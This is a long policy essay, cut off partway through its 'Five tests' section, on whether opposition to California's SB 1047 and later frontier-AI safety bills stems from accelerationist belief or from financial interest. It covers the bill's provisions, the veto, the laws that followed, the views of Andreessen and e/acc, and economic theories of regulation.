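# Accelerationist conviction and financial interest in the opposition to AI safety bills

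## What was SB 1047, and which bills came after it?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophes such as a biological attack or a cyberattack on the power grid. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it. Both houses of the legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Venture capital investors and several leading AI laboratories had campaigned against it. Over the next two years, similar bills followed in California, New York and Illinois, and part of the industry pressed the federal government to stop states from passing such laws. By 2026 the dispute had reached the congressional elections.

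### Why lawmakers count computation

The AI models at issue here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights. Computers train a model by repeatedly adjusting these numbers while processing text, images or other data. People in the field usually measure the scale of training by "training compute", the total number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations, that the computers perform.

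Regulators use a compute threshold like this one to pick out models of possible concern because larger training runs had been producing more capable models, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). The paper recommends counting only the main run. Developers often follow that run with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on extra data, and counting every round would force them to measure the model again each time. They can estimate compute before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. A high threshold also leaves out nearly every startup and university.

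Few specialists treat the compute threshold as a measure of danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk". It still favours compute as a starting point because it is easy to measure, but warns against using it to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. The proxy also weakens over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". In addition, no threshold in force counts inference, the computation a model uses while it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or samples many answers.

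Governments used the measure anyway. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report to the federal government when training used more than 10^26. Wiener said his bill drew heavily on that order, and he adopted its threshold. Laws that use such a threshold call the models above it "frontier models", meaning the most capable of their time.

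### What the bill would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) counted a model as a "covered model" only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. The smallest "computing cluster" the bill regulated, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, would need about eleven and a half days at full speed to perform that many operations.

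Fine-tuning a covered model also created a new one if it cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, and whoever did the fine-tuning became the new model's developer. A startup that adapted a large company's model below either threshold took on none of the developer's duties, which matters for the later argument over whether the bill threatened small firms.

SB 1047 covered a small set of extreme harms, which it called "critical harms." They included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted. The definition excluded harms from information that an ordinary person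 could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and tampering and write a "safety and security protocol" with a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer would publish a redacted copy, and the state's Attorney General could demand the full one. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill forbade release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

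The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which critics called a kill switch. The bill defined this as stopping the training of a covered model and stopping every copy or derivative "controlled by a developer". That limit addressed a concern about open weights, which are trained model parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. A company cannot switch off other people's copies of a model once its weights are public, and the final text did not require it to. But the company would still have had to consider what others might do with the weights before publishing them. Its testing had to account for later changes to the model, and the ban on risky releases covered harm caused through derivatives, which included unmodified copies and some fine-tuned ones.

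From January 2026, SB 1047 would have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year, publish a redacted audit report and send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. The Attorney General could have sued over violations, with penalties that scaled with the cost of training.

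The whistleblower rules were broader than the rest of the bill. They would have barred developers from stopping or punishing employees who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about a breach or an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers, and covered warnings about models too small to count as "covered models". Companies would have had to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who used it.

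The bill would also have required cloud providers to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down the machines those customers used. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the regulations. One seat would have gone to the open-source community, and no member could have had a financial interest in a regulated company. The bill also called for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the legislature had not yet funded.

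### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The industry's campaign grew over the summer. On 15 August Wiener amended the bill heavily, dropping a proposed state Frontier Model Division and the threat of perjury charges. By the final version he had also narrowed the shutdown rule and changed the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 to 16. Because the text had changed, the Senate voted again the next day, passing it by 30 to 9.

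The industry was split over the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Elon Musk, who owned the rival laboratory xAI, cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li also opposed it, as did several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, wanted Newsom to sign it.

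Governor Newsom vetoed the bill a month after it passed, objecting mainly to its threshold. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. The bill partly addressed this by requiring a state agency to revise the compute threshold every year from 2027 in light of new evidence. But the statute also set a minimum training cost of $100 million, which could change only with inflation, so a dangerous model that cost less to train would have stayed outside the law whatever the agency decided.

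Newsom also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used and whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He said it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. That is a fair description, since the bill's duties applied to a model regardless of its use. But it leaves out the reason for that design, which was fear of what a general-purpose model might enable in the wrong hands. A list of approved or high-risk uses does little to address that danger.

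Third, he wanted rules that rested on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he pointed to federal guidance and state risk reviews then in progress. He worried about harm to innovation, and he opened by saying that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve", agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted". He did not claim that faster AI development is good in itself. His first objection, taken literally, would lead to a law that covered more models than SB 1047 did.

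The legislature did not override him.

### What came after the veto

Over the next two years, the conflict was between states and the federal government as well as between companies and lawmakers. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over state law, and Congress can pass a statute that displaces state rules on a subject, which is called federal preemption. It can set a ceiling, which stops states from going further, or a floor, which lets stronger state laws stand. SB 1047 included a clause that yielded to any federal law that preempted it.

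Much of the later dispute in Congress was about that difference. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026 by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan released a revised outline that would preserve more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that there was still no comprehensive federal law at the start of December.

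Opponents of state regulation also tried to influence elections through super PACs, political committees that may raise unlimited sums from companies and individuals to spend on advertising for or against candidates. Super PACs may not give money to candidates or coordinate this spending with them.

The main events after the veto were these:

- 1 July 2025: the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast recounts.
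- 29 September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, which makes large developers disclose their safety frameworks; the Office of the Governor of California (2025) announced it a year to the day after the veto.
- 11 December 2025: President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.
- December 2025: New York enacted the RAISE Act, which National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* groups with SB 53 as a safety law for frontier developers.
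- 6 July 2026: Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the first state law to require annual outside audits of large frontier developers.
- 9 September 2026: Newsom signed SB 813, under which California will credential independent organisations to assess AI systems.
- 9 September 2026: he also signed AB 1405, which makes AI auditors register with the state from 2029.

Later laws revived parts of SB 1047. Illinois adopted its annual audit requirement, starting in 2028, with Anthropic's support and despite doubts from TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The Illinois law also uses the 10^26 threshold, but reserves the heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's two laws of September 2026 regulate auditors but don't require developers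 to hire one. Newsom had vetoed a shutdown requirement two years earlier, but nine days after signing these laws he issued an executive order that contemplated a government-verified "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

The people who fought these bills had money at stake. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz held shares in AI startups, and OpenAI and Meta were building models of the kind that SB 1047 regulated. Some opponents also had philosophical reasons to oppose the bills. Before Wiener introduced SB 1047, Marc Andreessen, the venture firm's co-founder, had argued in print that technology is the main source of human welfare and that slowing AI would cost lives. Either his investments or his philosophy alone might well have led someone to oppose the bill.

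## What do accelerationists believe, and what does it imply about regulation?

Andreessen set out that philosophy in two essays in 2023. *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June, responds to people who fear AI and proposes an AI policy. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October, presents a general theory of progress and discusses AI in only a few paragraphs. He calls his position techno-optimism. It includes accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development".

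### The argument of the manifesto

The manifesto is mostly a series of short declarations that begin "We believe", and Andreessen offers a reading list of "patron saints" in place of references. Underneath is an argument with five steps:

1. Human welfare depends on economic growth. Andreessen writes that everything good is "downstream of growth", and that societies which stop growing start fighting over what they have.
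2. Growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Rich countries are losing population and resources have limits, so only technology can sustain growth indefinitely.
3. Markets direct technology better than governments can. He relies here on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy lies scattered among buyers and sellers, where no central planner can collect it.
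4. AI matters more than most technologies because intelligence helps to solve every other problem. He expects it to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, among other causes.
5. Slowing AI therefore kills people. If AI could have prevented a death and someone prevented the AI, he calls that death "a form of murder".

Economists broadly agree that technology accounts for most long-run growth in income per person. The claim about markets is more doubtful as a guide to AI policy. Hayek was explaining why no central office could set prices and output for a whole economy. It doesn't follow that markets deal well with harm to bystanders, and pollution is the textbook case where they don't. A developer whose model helped someone build a biological weapon would pay for only a small part of the damage, which is the usual reason for wanting a law. Andreessen argues that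 technologically advanced societies end up less polluted than stagnant ones, but he has no equivalent answer for a disaster that nobody can clean up.

He opposes the state slowing technology down, but he doesn't object to government direction in general. In the manifesto he praises President Nixon's 1973 call for 1,000 nuclear power plants by the year 2000, which was a state target. In the June essay he wants governments to work with companies on defences against criminals who use AI, and to help American AI dominate the world market.

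Andreessen's manifesto contains no AI policy. It lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names of a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society. Andreessen also attacks the precautionary principle, the idea that a technology should be held back until it is known to be safe, and blames it for the failure to build more nuclear power. He counts regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels as enemies too. A reader could agree with all of this and still not know whether developers should have to publish their safety tests.

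### What the June essay says about risk

In his June essay, Andreessen goes through five fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, make inequality much worse, or help bad people do bad things. He dismisses the first four and accepts the last.

He calls the fear that AI will cause human extinction a "category error". He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, that it has no goals because it isn't alive, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also says people who predict catastrophe can't name a test that would prove them wrong, and he compares them to an apocalyptic cult.

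This does not answer SB 1047's concern with models that cause disasters while acting with little human oversight. A sufficiently capable program with a badly chosen objective can do that without being alive or wanting anything. Andreessen also assumes the point in dispute when he says that people control AI. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated the essay, noted that Andreessen promises AI tutors of infinite compassion and a few pages later insists that AI is only math. Jacobs also pointed out that language models had already behaved in ways their makers didn't plan. He objects to Andreessen's reasoning, though he sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone.

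Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis is fairer, because a forecast of doom that names no warning signs is hard to refute. But the repeatable tests in SB 1047 were one way to get the evidence he wanted.

He does accept one fear, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm, and most of SB 1047's critical harms are of this kind. But he argues that no new laws are needed because hacking, terrorism and making bioweapons are already crimes, and that defenders can use AI too. He wants no regulatory barriers to open-source AI "whatsoever". This position is reasonable for fraud or theft, but weaker for an attack that kills thousands of people, since prosecution comes too late and the defence has to work the first time. A person could share his whole theory of growth and still disagree with him about such attacks.

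### From Nick Land to e/acc

Andreessen took some of his vocabulary from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement. A pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Jezos and bayeslord, another pseudonymous user, published an early statement of its doctrine, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, on 10 July 2022. Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who founded the AI company Extropic.

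The name made fun of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has taken a strong interest in AI risk. Jezos gave this account in an online conversation with Andreessen in early 2023, available as a rough transcript, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). He said that the founders bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety, and that he also wanted to cheer up talented friends who were miserable because of predictions of doom. Bayeslord had read a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom as recommending world government and mass surveillance, and he feared that people with money and influence would act on it.

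Jezos and bayeslord base the doctrine in their notes on a claim about physics, that matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture and use more energy. They give life, intelligence and companies as examples. They call capitalism a form of intelligence because it moves resources towards organisations that use them well. They argue that regulators work from crude models of a system too complex to steer, and that regulators' rules reduce variety. They show why variety matters by citing a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher, under which the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members.

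But Fisher's theorem concerns a population in which some members fail and the rest carry on. That describes startups well but is a poor model for an accident that affects everyone, because there is no second civilisation to carry on. Jezos partly conceded this in the 2023 conversation when he said that more variance brings more potential for downside as well as upside. The notes also treat what the universe tends to do as a guide to what people ought to do. One reader replied underneath with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil.

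The idea of capitalism as an intelligence comes from Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at Warwick University in the 1990s, and Jezos and bayeslord credit him with it. Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* describes commerce and industry as driving each other in a runaway loop that has no purpose except its own growth, with mankind as "its temporary host, not its master." But Ali Breland, a journalist critical of e/acc, reports that its proponents distance themselves from Land, whose politics are far to the right.

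Andreessen borrowed Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" for the manifesto and listed Land among its patron saints, along with Beff Jezos and bayeslord. But he reversed Land's thesis, writing that the machine "works for us" and that people will always be the masters of technology. He knew Land's position, since he had explained in the 2023 conversation that Land thinks the machine has its own goals and has enslaved mankind. When another speaker said that e/acc regards capitalism as something that "keeps giving", Andreessen agreed that it was good. Land is less cheerful. In October 2025 he told Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, that the present acceleration "isn't progress".

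### Four beliefs that come apart

Accelerationism includes at least four beliefs: that technology is good for people, that markets handle it better than regulators do, that catastrophic AI risk is not real, and that it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity, a view called successionism. A person can hold any of these without the others, though critics and admirers often treat them as one creed.

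| | Technology is good | Markets beat regulators | Catastrophic AI risk is unreal | Replacing humans is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Yes | Yes, with state help on defence and against China | Rejects AI that turns on people; accepts misuse | No |
| Verdon (Beff Jezos) | Yes, as a way to spread intelligence | Yes | Thinks doom unlikely; fears concentrated power more | Open to it |
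| Land | No; it serves only itself | Thinks nobody can steer capitalism | No; doubts that people are in control | Treats it as a fact about capitalism, without approving |

Jezos and bayeslord come closest to successionism where they write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They add that some members, including Jezos, are post-humanists, who think that minds will have to move to non-biological material to spread to the stars. They dismiss attachment to the human form, comparing it to the old belief that the sun circles the earth. They don't recommend killing anybody, and "move" might mean that people change along with their machines. But unlike Andreessen, they don't make human survival a condition of the future they want. Breland's objection that e/acc neglects the place of humans in its future applies much better to their notes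 than to Andreessen's manifesto.

Verdon's position on risk is also more moderate than the slogans suggest. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* (December 2023), he called the concentration of AI in a few hands, especially companies allied with government, one of the biggest existential risks. He said he asks people who predict doom to lay out the chain of events and put a probability on each link, and that some link usually turns out to be very unlikely. This method can still leave a meaningful risk, since five links at 50 per cent each give a chance of about 3 per cent, and several different chains may end in the same disaster.

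Fear of concentrated power gives e/acc a reason to oppose some kinds of regulation more than others. Bayeslord told Andreessen that licences for training models, and controls on the chips used to train them, were a "massive risk" to acceleration. He also argued that keeping strong models behind company interfaces creates a gap between what the models can do and what the rest of society can defend against, while releasing them widely lets everyone adapt at once. This is a sincere objection to the parts of SB 1047 that would have held developers responsible for what others did with open weights. It is a much weaker objection to a rule that makes a few large laboratories publish their safety plans, because that rule stops nobody from building a model.

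None of these objections depends on successionism. Someone who distrusts regulators will oppose most AI bills whatever they think about humanity's long-term future, and Andreessen, whose firm campaigned hardest against such bills, flatly rejects replacing humans with AI.

### What a delay costs

Andreessen's charge of murder depends on a calculation he doesn't do. Suppose AI would prevent some number of deaths a year, and delaying it would lower the chance of a catastrophe. The deaths from delay would equal that yearly number multiplied by the length of the delay in years. The lives saved would equal, on average, the reduction in the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill.

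About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent 10 million of those deaths every year from the day it arrived, which is a generous assumption, a one-year pause would lead to 10 million deaths that AI would have prevented. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the pause would prevent as many deaths as it caused, on average, if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by 10 million divided by 8 billion, which is 0.125 percentage points, or one in 800. Even if AI prevented every death, the required reduction would be only 0.75 points. Counting future generations would lower it further.

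So the argument against a pause works only for someone who thinks a pause would do almost nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. Andreessen has two reasons to think so. One is his claim that AI will never turn on people. He would have to be nearly certain of this, because cutting the risk from 3 per cent to 2.8 would be enough to justify a year of extra work. His other reason is China. He calls Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI, and if a pause in America only handed China the lead, it might not reduce the danger at all. This is the better reason, because it could be right even if AI does turn on people. But it applies only to a pause by one country, not to a pause both countries agreed to.

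For smaller disasters, the calculation supports his position. If the worst outcome were an attack that killed a million people, a year's pause could save at most a million lives, and on the same assumption it would lead to ten million deaths. SB 1047's definition of critical harm covered events of that size and much smaller ones. But ten million is a guess, and probably too high for the early years, since new medicines still need trials and hospitals are slow to adopt new tools.

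The argument that delaying AI leads to deaths barely applies to a rule that causes no delay. Under SB 53, for example, staff can write the required safety framework while the model trains, so the time lost may be zero. Even if the paperwork held a model back for a week, the loss of life would be large (about 190,000 deaths on the same generous assumption) only if no competitor was selling a similar model. SB 1047 would not have imposed a pause, but it could have delayed a release. The length of the delay would have depended on how long the tests took and how often the ban on risky releases applied.

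Believers can also reply that small rules grow. In the June essay Andreessen calls the slippery slope "an inevitability". He was writing there about restrictions on speech, but he uses nuclear power as a similar example in the manifesto. In the 2023 conversation he said that Europe's data protection law had strengthened the large incumbents and that California had then copied it. He is also pessimistic about politics. In *How social media is saving the AI revolution*, Pethokoukis recalls that when Andreessen was asked in November 2023 why America wouldn't have another 50 years of stagnation, he replied that it probably would. Someone who expects the regulators to win has a reason to oppose even a harmless bill. But that reason rests on a forecast about legislatures, and it doesn't have the moral weight of the murder charge, because the bill itself wouldn't delay anything.

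### Profit as a public benefit

In the manifesto, Andreessen sees no conflict between doing good and making money. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep about 2 per cent of the economic value it produces, while the other 98 per cent goes to society. He concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic", by a ratio of 50 to 1.

Someone who believes this and owns shares in AI companies will think that a law that costs those companies a dollar of profit costs everyone else about fifty dollars. Lobbying against the law then looks like public service, and the lobbyist needn't hide a financial stake. Andreessen is open about his, and ends the June essay by saying that he and his firm are "thrilled to back" as many AI builders as they can. In the manifesto he accepts wealth as a motive but rates the satisfaction of building something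 higher.

The Nordhaus figure can't support all of this. It is an average over many past innovations, so it doesn't show how the gains from AI or the cost of a particular bill would be divided. It also measures only how sellers and buyers share a benefit, and leaves out the harm to third parties that safety bills are meant to prevent.

Several critics think the philosophy is an excuse. Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, calls both e/acc and effective altruism a "thin philosophical veneer" on Silicon Valley's old impulses. Strom-Olsen, in *The Self-Interested Case for Techno-Optimism*, published in October 2026, notes how well Andreessen's plan for saving the world fits with corporate self-enrichment. In the June essay, Andreessen uses the economists' story of Baptists and bootleggers, in which sincere reformers give cover to people who profit from a rule, and says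 that AI safety researchers "are paid to be doomers". Jacobs notes that Andreessen never asks how his own investments might affect his judgement.

In a friendly, informal conversation with the e/acc founders in early 2023, about a year before SB 1047, Andreessen said that the great problem since the 1970s had been too little change, that slow growth made politics a fight over who gets what share, and that the answer was to go faster. People who don't run venture funds hold similar views. The writer James Pethokoukis, in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, said he had yet to find a word in the manifesto that he disagreed with. The date of the conversation shows that Andreessen didn't invent the argument to stop SB 1047. It doesn't rule out financial interest, because he was already a technology investor, though a belief that serves his interests can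 also be sincere.

### Restatements in 2025 and 2026

Andreessen doesn't seem to have changed his mind, although he has written little on the subject since. In October 2026 the newest entry in his Substack archive was still *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), a July essay in which he and his partner Ben Horowitz call bad government policy the main threat to startups. In August 2025 his firm posted *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025), a podcast in which he again describes AI as code and likens the fear of it to the fear of nuclear power. On 1 January 2026 the firm reissued a conversation from October 2023, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. The firm evidently still stands by the manifesto, but a 2023 recording is poor evidence of what Andreessen thinks about the models of 2026.

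Verdon has also kept to his themes. In *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, which is undated, Hsu interviewed him for a documentary film, with segment titles such as "Accelerate or Die" and "Doomers Power Centralization". In 2026, Pethokoukis wrote about proposals in Congress to halt the construction of data centres, and predicted that if America stopped, it would stagnate and fall behind in a world dominated by China.

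Not everyone who argues in accelerationist terms still opposes slowing AI development. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, September 2026) argues for pacing the development of the most capable models, under the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

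## How can conviction be told apart from financial interest?

An investor who believes that slowing AI causes deaths will oppose a bill like SB 1047, and so will one who has no view on that and only wants his shares to rise. Both may argue that the bill will hold back progress, because that persuades legislators better than a complaint about their own losses. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* points out that Andreessen's agenda also suits his firm's AI portfolio, but that would be true even if he believed every word of his manifesto.

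To tell conviction from financial interest, an observer has to find situations where the two would lead people to act differently. Conviction here means a belief about technology, risk or government that would lead someone to oppose a bill even with no money at stake. Financial interest means money someone expects to gain or lose because of the bill, directly or through investments.

### What economists expect companies to want

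In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation themselves and that it mostly benefits them. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, limits on new competitors, rules that affect its product's substitutes and complements, and fixed prices.

One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing business to them. He compared the limits with the number of trucks on farms, the average distance that railways carried freight, and the quality of the roads. States allowed heavier trucks where farms had more trucks, and where rail journeys were long enough that trucks posed little threat to the railways. Together with road quality, these factors accounted for half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks and about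 a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

Stigler inferred railway managers' influence from the pattern of laws, so he didn't need to know what they believed. This method can work across 48 states, but it is much less useful for explaining why one firm opposed one bill.

To explain why voters put up with laws that favour an industry, Stigler borrowed an idea from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021). A small group of producers who each have a lot to gain organises more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although people now associate it with that idea. A critic writing in ProMarket fifty years later thought that he "overclaims". Stigler accepted that the state sometimes forces regulation on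 an unwilling industry, but he treated this as the exception. SB 1047 looks like one such case, since Google, Meta and OpenAI all fought it.

Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) turned Stigler's argument into a formal model in which the winning group provokes opposition as it takes more. The group must spend resources quieting that opposition, so it never gets everything it wants. This makes the theory more realistic. According to Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, Stigler's original version could not explain why regulators made electricity companies charge remote customers the same rate as customers next door to the grid.

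Peltzman also pointed out that rules with real benefits for health or safety can still favour large firms. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), his examples included drug trials, which large companies can afford more easily than small innovators, and the American banking reforms of 2010, which drove many small banks out of the market. So financial interest doesn't predict one position for the whole AI industry. A large laboratory might welcome a rule that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow, while an investor in those rivals would fight it.

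The economist Bruce Yandle added moral argument to this picture with the story of bootleggers and Baptists, which Andreessen used against AI safety researchers in his June essay. In the story, Baptists wanted to ban Sunday sales of alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted the same ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. R Street, a free-market think tank, applies the story to AI, arguing that safety advocates persuade lawmakers that a new technology is dangerous and established companies then shape the rules to raise their rivals' costs.

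Yandle's story fits opponents of regulation equally well. People who sincerely love technology can supply the moral case for investors who would lose money from a bill. But the believers and the profiteers in his story are different people. An accelerationist who runs a venture fund is both, so asking which group he belongs to doesn't help.

### How money and belief affect each other

People usually examine an argument less closely when they like its conclusion, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. An investor whose shares would lose value under a bill might read the arguments on both sides and sincerely find the ones against it more convincing. His belief still doesn't count as conviction if he would never have formed it without the shares. This is hard to check because a belief can outlast its cause, and he might go on opposing AI bills for years after selling every share.

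Conviction can also lead to financial interest. Someone who is optimistic about technology at 20 is more likely to found a technology company or join a venture fund, and so to own a lot of technology shares at 40. If this sorting were the only cause, most technology investors would still have both the belief and the stake, even though money had never changed anybody's mind.

The best evidence for telling conviction apart from financial interest comes from Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*. In February 2017 they contacted 4,245 founders and chief executives from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies, and 691 replied to their survey. For comparison, they surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

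The entrepreneurs were mostly Democrats, and 83 per cent supported higher taxes on incomes above a million dollars. But on regulation they were closest to Republican donors. When the researchers offered four combinations of views, 60 per cent of the entrepreneurs chose taxing the wealthy to fund social programmes while not regulating business tightly, compared with 35 per cent of Democratic donors.

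To find out whether the entrepreneurs were just defending their own industry, the researchers asked half of each sample whether it was fair for Uber to raise its prices when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise theirs on a holiday. Among the entrepreneurs, 93 per cent thought Uber's pricing was fair and 96 per cent thought the florists' was. Most Democrats and most Republicans in the public thought the florists' pricing was unfair. The entrepreneurs were also more opposed than Democrats to regulating finance, health insurance and oil, by 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was not significantly larger for drones, self-driving cars and internet data, where their industry's money was at stake.

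Broockman and colleagues then surveyed Stanford undergraduates, who had not yet made any money from technology. The combination of views most popular with entrepreneurs was chosen by 57 per cent of computer science majors and 39 per cent of biology majors, as we would expect if people who already hold those views are drawn to technology. But the computer science students didn't share the entrepreneurs' hostility to trade unions, which suggests that running a company changes people's views, perhaps because they have to pay wages. The researchers acknowledge that the students may have been thinking about their future wealth, though their support for taxing the rich makes that less likely.

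I think the survey makes it hard to argue that the technology industry's opposition to regulation is only a cover for financial interest. It doesn't show how much financial interest adds to that opposition. It sampled people who run companies rather than the investors who fund them, and it was done seven years before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

Campaign donations cost the donor money, but they still don't clearly separate conviction from financial interest. Political scientists distinguish donors who seek access, and give to whoever is likely to hold power, from ideological donors, who give to candidates they agree with. Broockman and colleagues report that technology employees had long given more to Democrats than to Republicans, including in presidential races, despite their views on regulation. That pattern is hard to explain as an attempt to get lighter regulation. But the totals don't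 show what each donor wanted, and a donor who cared only about AI would support friendly candidates in both parties whether the motive was belief or money.

### What researchers have found in AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society in January and February 2024, while Wiener was preparing and introducing his bill. In 15 interviews the experts said that industry shaped the agenda, for example by steering debate towards some problems and away from others. In 13 they pointed to direct advocacy such as lobbying. Most experts worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars. *A Framework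 for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for protection against competitors in recent decades.

The experts disagreed about why some companies supported regulation. One thought that some companies put public safety first. Another suspected that large companies wanted to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors would have to adopt them. None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time, so their opinions about motives are those of informed outsiders.

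Wei and colleagues also define regulatory capture without mentioning motive. Under their definition, it occurs when industry influence brings about a policy that goes against the public interest. A lobbyist could therefore capture a regulator while believing his own arguments, or argue for a good policy without believing in it. Most of the experts did not think anyone had yet captured American AI policy.

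Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, look at effects rather than motives, analysing how companies use safety and privacy techniques to avoid or shape regulation. They note that whether an argument is a pretext can depend on the speaker's intentions, and they don't claim that the techniques fail to protect people. In one of their examples, the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions for open-source models throughout SB 1047. Such exceptions would have helped both independent researchers and companies whose business depended on releasing models openly, so the request doesn't establish the coalition's motive.

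### Five tests

If someone held a belief before having a stake, the stake can't have created it. The Stanford students nearly pass this test, but Andreessen's 2023 essays don't, because he was already a technology investor when he wrote them. Even a belief that passes the test may be vaguer than the person's later opposition to a bill. A student who likes free markets has probably never considered who should pay when a stranger misuses an open model, and a stake he acquires later may determine his answer. Financial interest can also determine which of a person's old beliefs they spend money lobbying for.

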